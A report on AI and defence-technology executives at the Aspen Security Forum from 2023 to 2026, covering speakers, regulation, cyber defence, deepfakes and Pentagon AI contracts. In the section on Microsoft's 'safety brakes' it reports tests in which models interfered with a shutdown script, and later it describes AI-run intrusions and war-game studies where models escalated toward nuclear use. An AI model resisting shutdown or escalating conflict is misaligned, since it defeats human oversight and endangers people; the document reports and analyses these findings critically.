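# AI and defence-technology executives at the Aspen Security Forum, 2023–2026

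## The Aspen Security Forum and the companies that spoke there

The Aspen Security Forum is an annual conference in Aspen, Colorado, where government officials, military officers, business executives and journalists discuss national security in public. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, executives from five American technology companies have spoken there about artificial intelligence (AI), defence and related subjects. Google and Microsoft are the oldest and largest of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic develop the general-purpose AI models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Anduril builds drones, other autonomous weapons and the software that connects them. All five have sold to the US government. The organisers publish videos and transcripts, which provide a public record of how these companies describe the military uses of AI and its dangers.

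The Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that runs conferences and seminars, convened the first forum in June 2010 through its Homeland Security Program, with a narrower subject. The Institute's *The Aspen Security Forum 2010* (2010) announced two days on terrorism and preparedness, with topics such as aviation, borders and mass transit. By the time the Institute published *Aspen Security Forum Cancels 2020 Summer Event* (2020), in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the organiser was the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy programme of the Institute that dates from 1984. The group's co-chairs in 2026 are Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, and Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China. Anja Manuel, a partner with Rice in a consulting firm, directs both the group and the forum. The forum now describes itself as nonpartisan and as the premier conference of its kind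 in the United States.

The July meeting lasts four days. Most of it takes place on one stage, as panels moderated by a journalist or as one-to-one interviews, which the organisers call fireside chats. These sessions are on the record, and the Aspen Institute (2023) offered a livestream and press credentials. More than 600 people attended in person in 2026 and thousands watched online, according to the organisers' newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf* (Aspen Security Forum, 2026).

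The Aspen Security Forum also holds a smaller edition in Washington each December. The 2024 edition took a single afternoon, according to the agenda in the forum's *ASF: DC Edition* (2024). The 2025 edition drew over 250 people and, according to the forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2025), included one off-the-record discussion, with the deputy national security adviser Andy Baker. According to the Aspen Security Forum, the next Washington edition is on 9 December 2026, and the main forum moves to Napa, California, in July 2027. The Aspen Cyber Summit, which the Aspen Institute has held since 2016, is a separate event.

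### Who came

The table lists the serving executives of the five companies who were named on the July programmes. It draws on the Aspen Security Forum's session list for 2023, its programme (2024), its *2025 Agenda* (2025) and its *2026 Agenda* (2026).

| Year | Executive | Post | Company | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Christian (Chris) Brose | Chief strategy officer | Anduril | Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge |
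| 2023 | Kent Walker | President, global affairs | Google | The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2023 | Brad Smith | Vice chair and president | Microsoft | Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence |
| 2024 | Jason Clinton | Chief information security officer | Anthropic | AI Security Breakfast (off stage) |
| 2024 | Heather Adkins | Vice president, cybersecurity resilience | Google | AI Security Breakfast (off stage) |
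| 2024 | Chris Brose | Chief strategy officer | Anduril | The Future of Military Power |
| 2024 | Kent Walker | President, global affairs | Google | Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy |
| 2024 | Teresa Hutson | Corporate vice president, technology for fundamental rights | Microsoft | Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI |
| 2024 | Anna Makanju | Vice president, global affairs | OpenAI | Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI |
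| 2025 | Chris Brose | President and chief strategy officer | Anduril | From Acquisition to Adoption; A New Playbook |
| 2025 | Tarun Chhabra | Head of national security | Anthropic | Cracking the Code |
| 2025 | Katrina Mulligan | OpenAI for Government | OpenAI | Cracking the Code |
| 2025 | Ginny Badanes | General manager, Tech for Society | Microsoft | From Cybercrime to Deepfakes |
| 2025 | Kent Walker | President, global affairs | Google | Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era |
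| 2026 | Tarun Chhabra | Head of national security | Anthropic | The China Challenge |
| 2026 | Lisa Monaco | President, global affairs | Microsoft | The New Security Imperative |
| 2026 | Chris Brose | President and chief strategy officer | Anduril | The Future of NATO |

Excluding the breakfast, nine people made sixteen appearances on the main stage. Brose made five of them and was the only one who came every year. None of the five companies sent its chief executive. The most senior speakers were Smith, Microsoft's president, and Brose, who had become Anduril's president by 2025. OpenAI sent its head of global affairs and then a representative of its government business, and Anthropic sent its head of national security twice. Chief executives of other companies have spoken at the forum, including Pat Gelsinger, then head of the chipmaker Intel, in 2023.

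Several of the nine came to their companies from government. Brose had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Judging by their titles, none of the nine leads research or model safety testing, so they can speak with more authority about what their companies want from government than about what a given model did in a test.

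Anthropic first appeared on an Aspen Security Forum programme in 2024, at a breakfast in the Google Pavilion moderated by a vice president of Google's public-sector business. There is little public record of the breakfast, which is not on the forum's list of recorded sessions for that year.

By 2026 the labs were less visible. Nobody from OpenAI or Google was on the programme, and neither of the two panels with AI in the title had a speaker from any of the five companies. One of those panels had speakers from Intel, the venture capital firm a16z, the Hewlett Foundation and the Dutch government. The other paired a former director of the National Security Agency with an executive of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Chhabra spoke on the China panel.

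The four July programmes list nobody from two other companies that a reader might expect, Palantir and Scale AI. Palantir makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, and Scale AI prepares training data and has its own defence business. For the Washington editions, neither these companies nor the five in the table appear among the positions that the Aspen Security Forum listed for its 2023 speakers, in the 2024 agenda or in the Forum's *2025 Speakers* (2025).

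Palantir had a speaker at the Aspen Security Forum in the early 2010s. The forum's archive has a panel from that time with Mike Leiter, then senior counsel at Palantir and a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, and Matthew Olsen, his successor at the centre. The later absence could have been the companies' choice or the organisers', and the programmes do not show which. Staff of either firm may also have sat in the audience.

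Speakers also came from other technology firms in the same years, including Amazon, Intel and smaller defence suppliers such as Govini and HawkEye 360. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is not in the table because he joined the 2024 China panel as chair of a policy organisation.

### The Pentagon's withdrawal in 2025

On Monday 14 July 2025, the day before the forum opened, the Department of Defense withdrew all its speakers. The Washington Times (2025) named four of them: Navy Secretary John Phelan, Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command, General Stephen Whiting of Space Command and General Bryan Fenton of Special Operations Command.

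The Pentagon gave political reasons for withdrawing from the forum. As Axios reported in *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum*, spokeswoman Kingsley Wilson accused the event of promoting "the evil of globalism, disdain for our great country" and hatred of the president. She also objected to the former officials on the guest list, blaming them for chaos abroad and failure at home. Chief spokesman Sean Parnell said the forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reposted a headline about the withdrawal with the comment "Correct."

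In a statement the same day, the Aspen Security Forum (2025) said it had hosted Republicans and Democrats for more than a decade and had invited several cabinet-level leaders of the Trump administration. "We will miss the participation of the Pentagon, but our invitations remain open," it added. Adam Boehler, the State Department's envoy for hostages, was still on the programme.

The withdrawal matters here because it left fewer officials to respond to the companies on stage. In 2023 all three main-stage sessions in the table included a serving US official. Walker sat with the White House science adviser, Smith with the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, and Brose with two senior Pentagon technology officials. In 2024 only Walker's panel had one, the deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger. In 2025 and 2026 none did. The Pentagon's decision explains only part of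 this decline, which had begun a year earlier, and the programmes do not show which panels the withdrawn speakers would have joined. Still, The Washington Times reported that their topics were to include the effect of AI on national security. In 2025 executives urged faster military adoption of AI with no Pentagon official on their panels.

The department had still not returned in 2026. That year's programme lists none of the department's serving officials or officers, though Robert Lighthizer, who chairs one of its advisory boards, spoke about trade. Phelan and Fenton both appeared, but they had left their posts by then.

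### How to weigh the record

Much of what the executives said concerns their employers' business. Fortune (2025) described the technology industry's shift from the years when Google staff protested against military work to a time when large technology firms and AI developers were signing contracts with the Pentagon. An executive who calls for the armed forces to buy commercial AI faster may be giving good advice, but their company would earn money from those purchases.

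Some of these companies also help fund the forum. Google and Microsoft were among the supporters the Aspen Institute named in 2023. The Aspen Security Forum (2026) named Anduril and Microsoft among eight "premier partners" and thanked Anthropic and Google in a second group. OpenAI is on neither list. The Aspen Strategy Group lists its own donors separately, and none of the five companies is on that list.

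Seven of the eight premier partners of 2026, all but the Rockefeller Foundation, had someone on stage that year. This does not show that sponsors get speaking places because they pay. The organisers of a security conference would probably invite Microsoft and Anduril anyway, and Google gave support in 2026 but had no speaker on the programme. The Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* (2015) forbids funders to dictate or veto content or participants. It seems fair to assume that sponsors do not write the questions and that the organisers have reasons to keep them happy. The Aspen Security Forum's website carries articles from partners, including two that promote Microsoft's security products, and Manuel, the forum's director, twice appeared alongside Walker as a fellow panellist.

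Short sessions also left little time for follow-up or audience questions. The companies' main-stage sessions with published times ran for 30 to 50 minutes. Walker shared half an hour with two other panellists in 2025, which left them at most ten minutes each on average, and Chhabra was one of four on a 50-minute panel in 2026. The moderators mostly cover diplomacy, war or politics. Of the fourteen main-stage sessions in the table, only one had a moderator with a technology title, Ryan Heath of Axios in 2023. A subject may therefore be missing as much because the moderator did not raise it as because the executive did not, so silence on a risk is weak evidence that a company ignores it.

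The published text also contains mistakes. The summary attached to the Aspen Security Forum's *Welcome Remarks* (2024), for example, gives the name of the forum's director as "Anna Manjuel". Names, figures and exact phrasing are therefore less reliable than the general sense of an answer. The programmes may also be wrong about who spoke, since the organisers warn that speakers may change. The 2024 programme put Rice on the panel with Microsoft and OpenAI, but the list of recorded sessions leaves her out.

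### Terms

The discussions at Aspen turn on a small vocabulary, which speakers seldom stop to define.

- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.
- A frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.
- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy of them can run the model.
- An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.
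- Adoption means the use of AI by a country's own government, armed forces and firms.
- Diffusion means the spread of a country's AI systems to users in other countries.
- A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's decision before it takes effect.
- Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
- Pre-release access means letting a government examine a model before the public can use it.
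- Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, for example from biological weapons made with AI's help or from AI that escapes human control.

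## 2023 and 2024: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on safeguards, cyberattacks and elections

When the forum met in July 2023, ChatGPT was eight months old and the United States had no law setting safety rules for general-purpose AI models. The executives from Google and Microsoft accepted that regulation was coming and argued mainly about its form. Microsoft's president also faced questions about a theft of government email from his company's servers.

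### Google on regulation

Kent Walker of Google shared a panel with Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. According to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Prabhakar wanted every AI system to be "safe and effective" before its release. She admitted that nobody yet had the tools to tell whether a model met that standard, which she called "a bad place to be".

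Walker replied that a single standard for general-purpose models would be very hard to write. He said regulators should instead judge AI "application by application", with stricter rules for high-risk uses than for search or translation. Health care, finance and transport have had regulators for decades, and a company that adapts a model for one of those fields can test it against the field's established measures.

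This seems right where a regulator already oversees the user. A medical regulator can ask how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour without deciding whether the underlying model is safe in general. It works less well for misuse outside licensed businesses. No medical or banking regulator oversees someone who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen, so the obvious places to stop them are the model and the company that runs it. Prabhakar mentioned biosecurity twice. Walker did not mention it, though his list of Google's research topics included "goal alignment", the problem of making a system pursue the aims its designers intend.

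Walker described several layers of governance. Companies would build in security from the start, and industry groups would set common standards, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. Governments could write some of those standards into law, and bodies such as the G7 and the OECD would address cross-border risks. Google's *On the Ground* (2023), the company's own account of the week, highlighted his phrase "a system of governance".

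The moderator asked Prabhakar whether any AI chief executive had invited her staff to look "under the hood" of a model, but she did not say. As an example of outside scrutiny, Walker said Google and other companies would soon let hackers at the DEF CON convention attack their models. Red-teaming of this kind can find weaknesses that a skilled stranger can exploit quickly, but it is a weaker test of what a specialist could do with the same model over several weeks.

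Walker also said that countries should compete to have the best AI regulation, not the first, and that it would be worth taking six months or a year to find the right mix of measures. Prabhakar expected several waves of action and wanted Congress to pass privacy legislation immediately. Heidi Heitkamp, a former Democratic senator on the same panel, pointed out that rules can also protect companies, because a firm that follows an accepted standard has a defence if someone sues it.

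On 21 July, the forum's last day, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Walker had left Aspen for the ceremony. A photograph published with the Associated Press report *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) shows him watching Biden arrive.

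The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team major new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability and the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-made audio and images. Google agreed to test models for biological risk in the same week that Walker did not mention the subject on stage, which is a reason not to read much into his silence.

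The commitments carried no penalties, and most covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and its rivals. The text also described red-teaming as still "an open area of scientific inquiry", the same point Prabhakar made about missing tools.

### Microsoft's safety brakes

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke the day after Walker, alongside Rob Joyce, director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA). The transcript is the Aspen Security Forum's *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The moderator, Susan Glasser of *The New Yorker*, asked how feasible it was to maintain human control, one of the principles for AI that Smith had published.

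Smith began with the fear that machines will "destroy us all". He said dozens of films and novels share a plot in which a human builds a machine, it turns on its maker, and the human survives by unplugging it. He thought people should take the concern seriously, and that these stories already contained the remedy, which is being able to turn the machine off. He said engineers should build "safety brakes" around the model and into the data centre where it runs, especially when the system controls electricity, water or traffic. He compared these to circuit breakers, emergency brakes on buses and safety brakes in elevators.

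The analogy is good for ordinary malfunctions but weaker for the films' scenario. A circuit breaker works partly because electricity cannot plan a way around it. An AI agent pursuing a goal may treat a shutdown as an obstacle, so the switch has to be out of its reach. Somebody also has to recognise the danger in time and be willing to switch off a system on which a city's water may depend. There must also be no copy of the model running elsewhere.

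Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, in order to finish their tasks. The tests were artificial and the results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, but they are some evidence against relying on a brake that works only if the model complies. Smith's proposal to put brakes in the data centre as well looks stronger, because operators can cut the power or the network whether or not the model complies. This would not stop a model that was already running elsewhere.

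Smith wanted to be sure that nobody would "wake up in the morning and find that machines started a war". He thought humans should stay in the loop or "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises a system and can step in without approving each action. He wanted governments to agree on this norm, and the Department of Defense and NATO to back it with deterrence.

He allowed one exception, for cyber defence at machine speed. In 2022, he said, an AI system had detected and responded to an attack on a Ukrainian shipping company before any person saw it. This use is easy to justify because blocking malicious software on a client's own network harms nobody else and is usually simple to undo. Smith did not say whether the exception would cover a system that attacked the attacker's computers in return, where defence is harder to distinguish from offence.

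### Stolen email and stolen models

Glasser had opened the session with that month's news that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for American officials. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts. The hackers reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the Aspen Strategy Group co-chair, who was then ambassador to China.

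The intruders had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret code for confirming users' identities, and used it to forge the tokens that give access to an account. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open government accounts too. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did because it had detailed logs that came only with a premium licence.

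On stage, Smith listed the theft alongside destructive attacks, ransomware and influence operations, and spoke of attackers' "growing sophistication". Joyce called it "a fairly traditional threat" because states routinely spy. Neither discussed what Microsoft had done wrong, and Glasser did not ask. This may be partly because the investigation was only weeks old.

The Board was much harsher in March 2024. It found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It had also left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months after admitting the error to the Board. Joyce, who took part in the review, endorsed its conclusions and credited Microsoft with significant efforts to improve since then (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review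 Board*).

Microsoft's security came up again in the Aspen Security Forum's *From Cybercrime to Deepfakes* (2025). The moderator, Steve Clemons, asked the company's speaker, Ginny Badanes, about a news report that Chinese workers were helping to maintain Pentagon computer systems under the supervision of people with security clearances. Badanes said that colleagues were working closely with the customer and that she had little to add.

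In 2023 Joyce also warned about the theft of AI models. He said the government had contacted the leading developers to make sure that hostile states and criminals did not steal their models and run them without the controls that a company like Microsoft would impose. A thief who has the weights can ignore the developer's usage rules and try to train away the model's refusals, and Smith's brakes in the data centre would no longer help.

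Under the voluntary commitments, companies would limit access to unreleased weights to staff who needed it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. The email case suggests this could be difficult, because one of the world's largest software companies lost a closely guarded secret without noticing. However, a thief would find a frontier model's weights harder to copy unnoticed than a signing key, because the weights take up far more storage.

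### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Joyce predicted in 2023 that AI would bring a "huge advantage to the defense", at least in the near term. He said this was mainly because AI was good at recognising AI-generated material and defenders had far more resources than the criminals then experimenting with the technology. Smith was similarly hopeful. He said defence had so far beaten offence in the cyber war over Ukraine, helped by faster detection and by software that sends each new attack's signature to every protected device.

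Walker made a more ambitious claim in July 2024. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024), he thought AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which the defender has to be right every time and the attacker only once. He thought it could find and repair weaknesses and improve the quality of new code. He was speaking on a panel with Anne Neuberger, a White House official, on the day a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. He also promoted the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google and other developers had announced the day before as a group for sharing security practices.

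Walker's other theme was the software supply chain. He said a company is only as strong as its weakest vendor. The outage was a good example, although no attacker was involved.

Jeremy Fleming, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, agreed that defenders were ahead but expected to worry more once AI systems could act on their own. He also said more than Walker about fraud, which he named as one of the crimes a British citizen was most likely to suffer. In 2023, the founder of the snack company Kind had asked Walker about it directly, complaining that advertisers had used his likeness to sell weight-loss gummies and that Google made money from false advertising. Walker answered that AI had helped to cut views of rule-breaking videos on YouTube from one in 100 to one in 1,000 over about eight years. If the figures are right, that is a real improvement, but it concerns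 videos rather than the advertisements the founder had complained about.

By 2025 Joyce had left government and changed his mind. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Cyber Intelligence* (2025), he said offence now had "a tremendous advantage". A version of GPT-4 had produced working attacks in 87% of test cases when given only a description of the flaw. An AI system led the rankings at HackerOne, a company through which hackers test clients' defences with permission. Another had beaten 95% of about 400 human teams in a hacking contest that March. Joyce expected AI to worsen the patching problem, because a tool that can debug software can also find the flaws that attackers need.

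Joyce's 2023 forecast was largely about detection, such as spotting malicious messages and intrusions. His 2025 forecast was about finding flaws, where both sides can use the same tools but defenders have more left to do. They have to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The CrowdStrike outage showed what can happen when a company rushes or botches the installation. Joyce still thought that a defender who uses AI should beat an attacker who does not.

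Microsoft's position had changed less. Two days after Joyce spoke, Badanes told the same forum that most people in cyber defence expected AI to be more useful for protection than for attack. On Joyce's panel, Johan Gerber, Mastercard's head of security solutions, took a middle view and thought the outcome would depend on how much defenders invested. Judging by the evidence Joyce gave, his original forecast held for about two years at most.

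### Elections and deepfakes

Anna Makanju of OpenAI and Teresa Hutson of Microsoft spoke in July 2024, less than four months before the US presidential election. According to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript, *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024), Condoleezza Rice joined them. The moderator, Alex Ward of *Politico*, asked how defenders were faring against foreign propaganda made with AI.

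Both executives were fairly confident. Makanju said that OpenAI had shut down several influence operations that used its tools, and that AI let its investigators do in minutes what had once taken days. "The bad guys don't really know how to use this stuff yet," she said. Ward replied, "But they will." OpenAI did not let users generate images of real people and was holding back its voice and video tools until it had "absolute confidence" in the safeguards. Hutson said that attacks by foreign states had not been very effective, partly because crowds of people online challenged false stories almost immediately. She was more worried about one-to-one messages, because the crowd doesn't see them and can't challenge them.

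Microsoft had been training parties and candidates to recognise deepfakes, which are convincing imitations of a real person's face or voice. Its staff had attended the Republican convention that week and would go to the Democratic one. Both companies also supported provenance technology, which attaches a signed record of origin to a picture or video. Hutson gave the example of a Russian fake with a BBC logo, which a viewer could check against the BBC's signature. Rice and Hutson agreed that technology was only part of the problem, since propaganda works best on people who already distrust their institutions.

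When Ward asked about regulation, Hutson said he wanted federal rules, including a ban on fake sexual images of real people, and feared that 50 different sets of state rules would make business impossible. Makanju praised the AI Safety Institute, a US government body for testing models, because she thought the debate lacked a scientific basis. "We don't even know what you know catastrophic risk means," she said, or how to measure it. Prabhakar had admitted much the same gap a year earlier. Ward moved on to an audience question, and nobody discussed the point further.

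Looking back on the 2024 elections in the summer of 2025, Badanes said people had constantly asked Microsoft whether deepfakes would destroy democracy. Technology companies had made voluntary commitments, she said, because legislation could not arrive in time. She compared deepfakes to email spam, which still exists but has become controllable through law, technical filters and public education. When an audience member asked whether AI could hijack nuclear weapons, she turned to a threat for which she saw evidence, noting that someone had recently used a deepfake of Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact foreign leaders.

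Her fellow panellist Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security, wanted to ban deepfakes in political advertisements and put warning labels on other AI-made content. He opposed letting the government decide what counts as fake news.

The 2026 midterm elections went differently from what the two companies had prepared for. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. Its early September report, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), identified at least 164 such advertisements. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the group's count had reached 220 videos and $137 million by 11 October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*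 (Deck, 2026) put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, with 90% of the advertisements coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

In 2024 Makanju and Hutson talked mostly about foreign states and treated American campaigns as possible victims, but in 2026 the campaigns were using AI in their own advertisements. Rogelberg describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a fabricated monologue on God and gender. OpenAI's rule against images of real people could not prevent this once campaigns could use other tools. Some advertisements in the count were not deepfakes and used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake.

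More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice that AI had helped make them. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that there was still no federal regulation of AI in political advertising. Badanes's comparison with spam was therefore not properly tested, because the legal part of her remedy was missing. Researchers could identify many of the advertisements during the campaign, yet spending on them kept rising, so detection was not the main obstacle either.

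Nobody yet knows whether the advertisements changed any election results. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the advertisements may influence even voters who recognise them as AI-generated, and that other voters may stop believing anything they see.

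## 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Anduril on faster military adoption

On 17 July 2025 Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic and Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI shared a 45-minute panel with Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman who runs the Aspen Institute's programme for members of Congress. Three days earlier the Pentagon had announced contracts with both companies. The transcript, *Cracking the Code* (Aspen Security Forum, 2025), shows that both executives thought the government was adopting AI too slowly. They said much less about safeguards than Google and Microsoft executives had in 2023.

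### Three contests with China

Chhabra said the United States and China were competing to build the best models, spread them abroad and adopt AI at home. He thought America could have the best models and the most foreign users and still suffer a "strategic surprise" if it adopted AI too slowly. This is plausible, since a model gives no military advantage if no military unit uses it. But neither he nor Mulligan offered evidence of how far China's armed forces had adopted AI, so the audience could not judge whether America was behind.

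Mulligan thought public distrust could hold adoption back. She cited a survey by the consultancy Edelman in which trust in AI was between 30 and 40 per cent in the United States and Britain, and between 70 and 80 per cent in China and much of the developing world.

Chhabra also wanted more power stations. He said China had added about 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in the previous year and the United States about 56. Official statistics roughly support him. China reported about 430 gigawatts of new capacity for 2024, and the US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6, excluding small rooftop systems. But capacity is a plant's maximum output, and wind and solar, which made up more than four-fifths of China's additions, produce far less than that on average. The same is true of the American additions, which were mostly solar panels and batteries.

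Later that month Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. That is about as much capacity as the country added in 2024, though data centres also need power at night, when solar panels produce none. Anthropic has a direct interest in the matter because it would be among the main users of this power.

### What OpenAI would and would not do

Mulligan said that when she joined OpenAI a year and a half earlier, people in her field talked about risk nearly all the time. She welcomed the shift towards discussing what might go wrong "if we don't get the opportunity side right". She said she always told people who asked that the biggest risk from AI was to keep doing things as before.

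She said this just after the moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, had asked whether AI could help the Pentagon pass an audit. The remark is sensible about accounting but hard to defend as a ranking of AI's dangers, because a department that adopts software two years late can catch up, while nobody can recall a released pathogen. A year earlier, Mulligan's colleague Anna Makanju had said on the same stage that nobody knew how to measure catastrophic risk.

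Mulligan was more careful about combat. When Collins asked about using AI on the battlefield, Mulligan advised the government not to start there, because the models needed more testing before anyone relied on them in war. She would begin with the military health system, research on traumatic brain injury, back-office work and sorting the intelligence agencies' data. She described mass surveillance and taking humans out of critical decisions as things "we aren't in the business of doing right now". She added that she did not know what the future would hold and that OpenAI would have to "stress test" its policies as models improved.

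These were OpenAI's limits in July 2025, and she did not promise to keep them. She also said that OpenAI had shown officials what its models could do for drone development and satellite image analysis. She hoped it would build custom models with no commercial use, to give the government an "asymmetric advantage". In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute centred on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

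Chhabra thought the labs and the Pentagon had not worked out how AI agents might be used in war. When Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* asked for an example, Chhabra suggested a team of agents operating in cyberspace and said the question would become urgent sooner than people expected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation.

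### The Pentagon contracts

The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI on 14 July, the same day the department withdrew its speakers from Aspen. Each company could earn up to $200 million for developing "agentic AI workflows". The office's chief, Doug Matty, said the technology would serve the "warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems.

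OpenAI had won its award a month earlier. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it covered back-office functions and frontline operations, with completion due in July 2026. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. The Washington Times quoted the Pentagon, which referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains", and OpenAI's announcement, which stressed administrative work. Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* adds that OpenAI had prohibited the use of its technology in combat until 2024. So Mulligan's advice to start with health care was her company's preference, and the contract allowed other uses.

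Both speakers praised the contracts for being open-ended. The Pentagon normally decides in private what it needs and then asks industry to build it. Under these contracts, Chhabra said, it was basically asking the labs for time and expertise to help work out what the capabilities could be. He saw real progress since the previous year, when a White House memorandum told agencies to run pilots. He also praised a new Army detachment that brings in technologists as lieutenant colonels to help define requirements. Its first four members included OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil.

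The case for this approach is fairly strong. An official who has never used an agent cannot write a good specification for one, and a small first payment is a cheap way to learn. But the approach also lets the seller help define what the buyer needs. Mulligan said the labs had "better insight into what it should be doing" than the government did. Earlier she had said the best ideas would come from soldiers and intelligence officers, which is a better reason for giving them the tools. Without fixed requirements it is also harder to tell whether a project has failed, and nobody on the panel explained who would judge the results.

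### Whether private companies built AI alone

Mulligan also claimed that AI was the first technology of such consequence in American history to be developed "exclusively by the private sector". She said the government had a role in developing electricity, nuclear technology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, GPS and the internet.

Her list is right about GPS, the internet and nuclear weapons, which began as military projects. Public grants supported much of the university research behind CRISPR. Electricity is a poor example, because Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882 with private investors' money, and large federal programmes, such as rural electrification, came in the 1930s. AI did not come from companies alone, since the US Navy paid for early work on neural networks in the 1950s and federal research agencies supported the field for decades.

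It is easier to defend the narrower claim that private companies pay for and run the training of frontier models, and that officials may learn what a model can do only shortly before the public does. That is enough to support her proposal that the government should be able to look "under the hood" before a release. She said this happened only in "anecdotal ways", when people like her and Chhabra decided to brief officials.

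OpenAI and Anthropic had each already agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. These agreements were voluntary, and Mulligan seemed to want something more regular, an idea that returned in a 2026 executive order. Dent wanted Congress to appoint a commission of experts on AI regulation before a disaster, rather than afterwards as it had with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

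Mulligan came back to electricity when an audience member asked about children and mentioned a child who had attempted suicide after talking to a chatbot. She said people sit safely beside sockets that could kill them because manufacturers and government worked out how to make electricity safe. In fact, insurers and engineers did much of the early work. They set up a testing laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, in the 1890s and wrote a national wiring code in 1897, which cities and states later put into law. In 2023, Kent Walker of Google had used the laboratory as a model for AI standards.

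### Nuclear laboratories and nuclear war games

Mulligan said OpenAI had placed model weights outside its own infrastructure for the first time, on a classified government supercomputer. The machine is Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which shares it with two other nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI had announced the plan in January 2025.

A second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target, but a classified network with vetted staff is probably harder to break into than most commercial systems. The bigger change may be in who controls the model. A company can usually monitor its own service for misuse and cut off a customer. On a closed government network, it sees only what the government lets it see, and the laboratory would be able to keep running the model even if OpenAI objected to a use. Any limits would then depend on the contract and on laboratory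 staff respecting it. Mulligan did not discuss this and was not asked about it.

She thought the model could help scientists certify each year that the nuclear stockpile still works, and so help the United States avoid nuclear testing. The country has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, though his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions.

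Mulligan had brought up the laboratories in reply to Emma Belcher, president of the Plowshares foundation, who works to reduce nuclear threats. Belcher had asked about recent studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often. Mulligan did not know the studies. She said OpenAI had hosted a war game at Aspen before the main programme and "it didn't lead to that outcome". She did not describe the scenario or say what part AI had played in it.

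A single game is weak evidence, but *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, had already tested five models that each ran simulated countries. All five tended to escalate, in rare cases to the point of deploying nuclear weapons.

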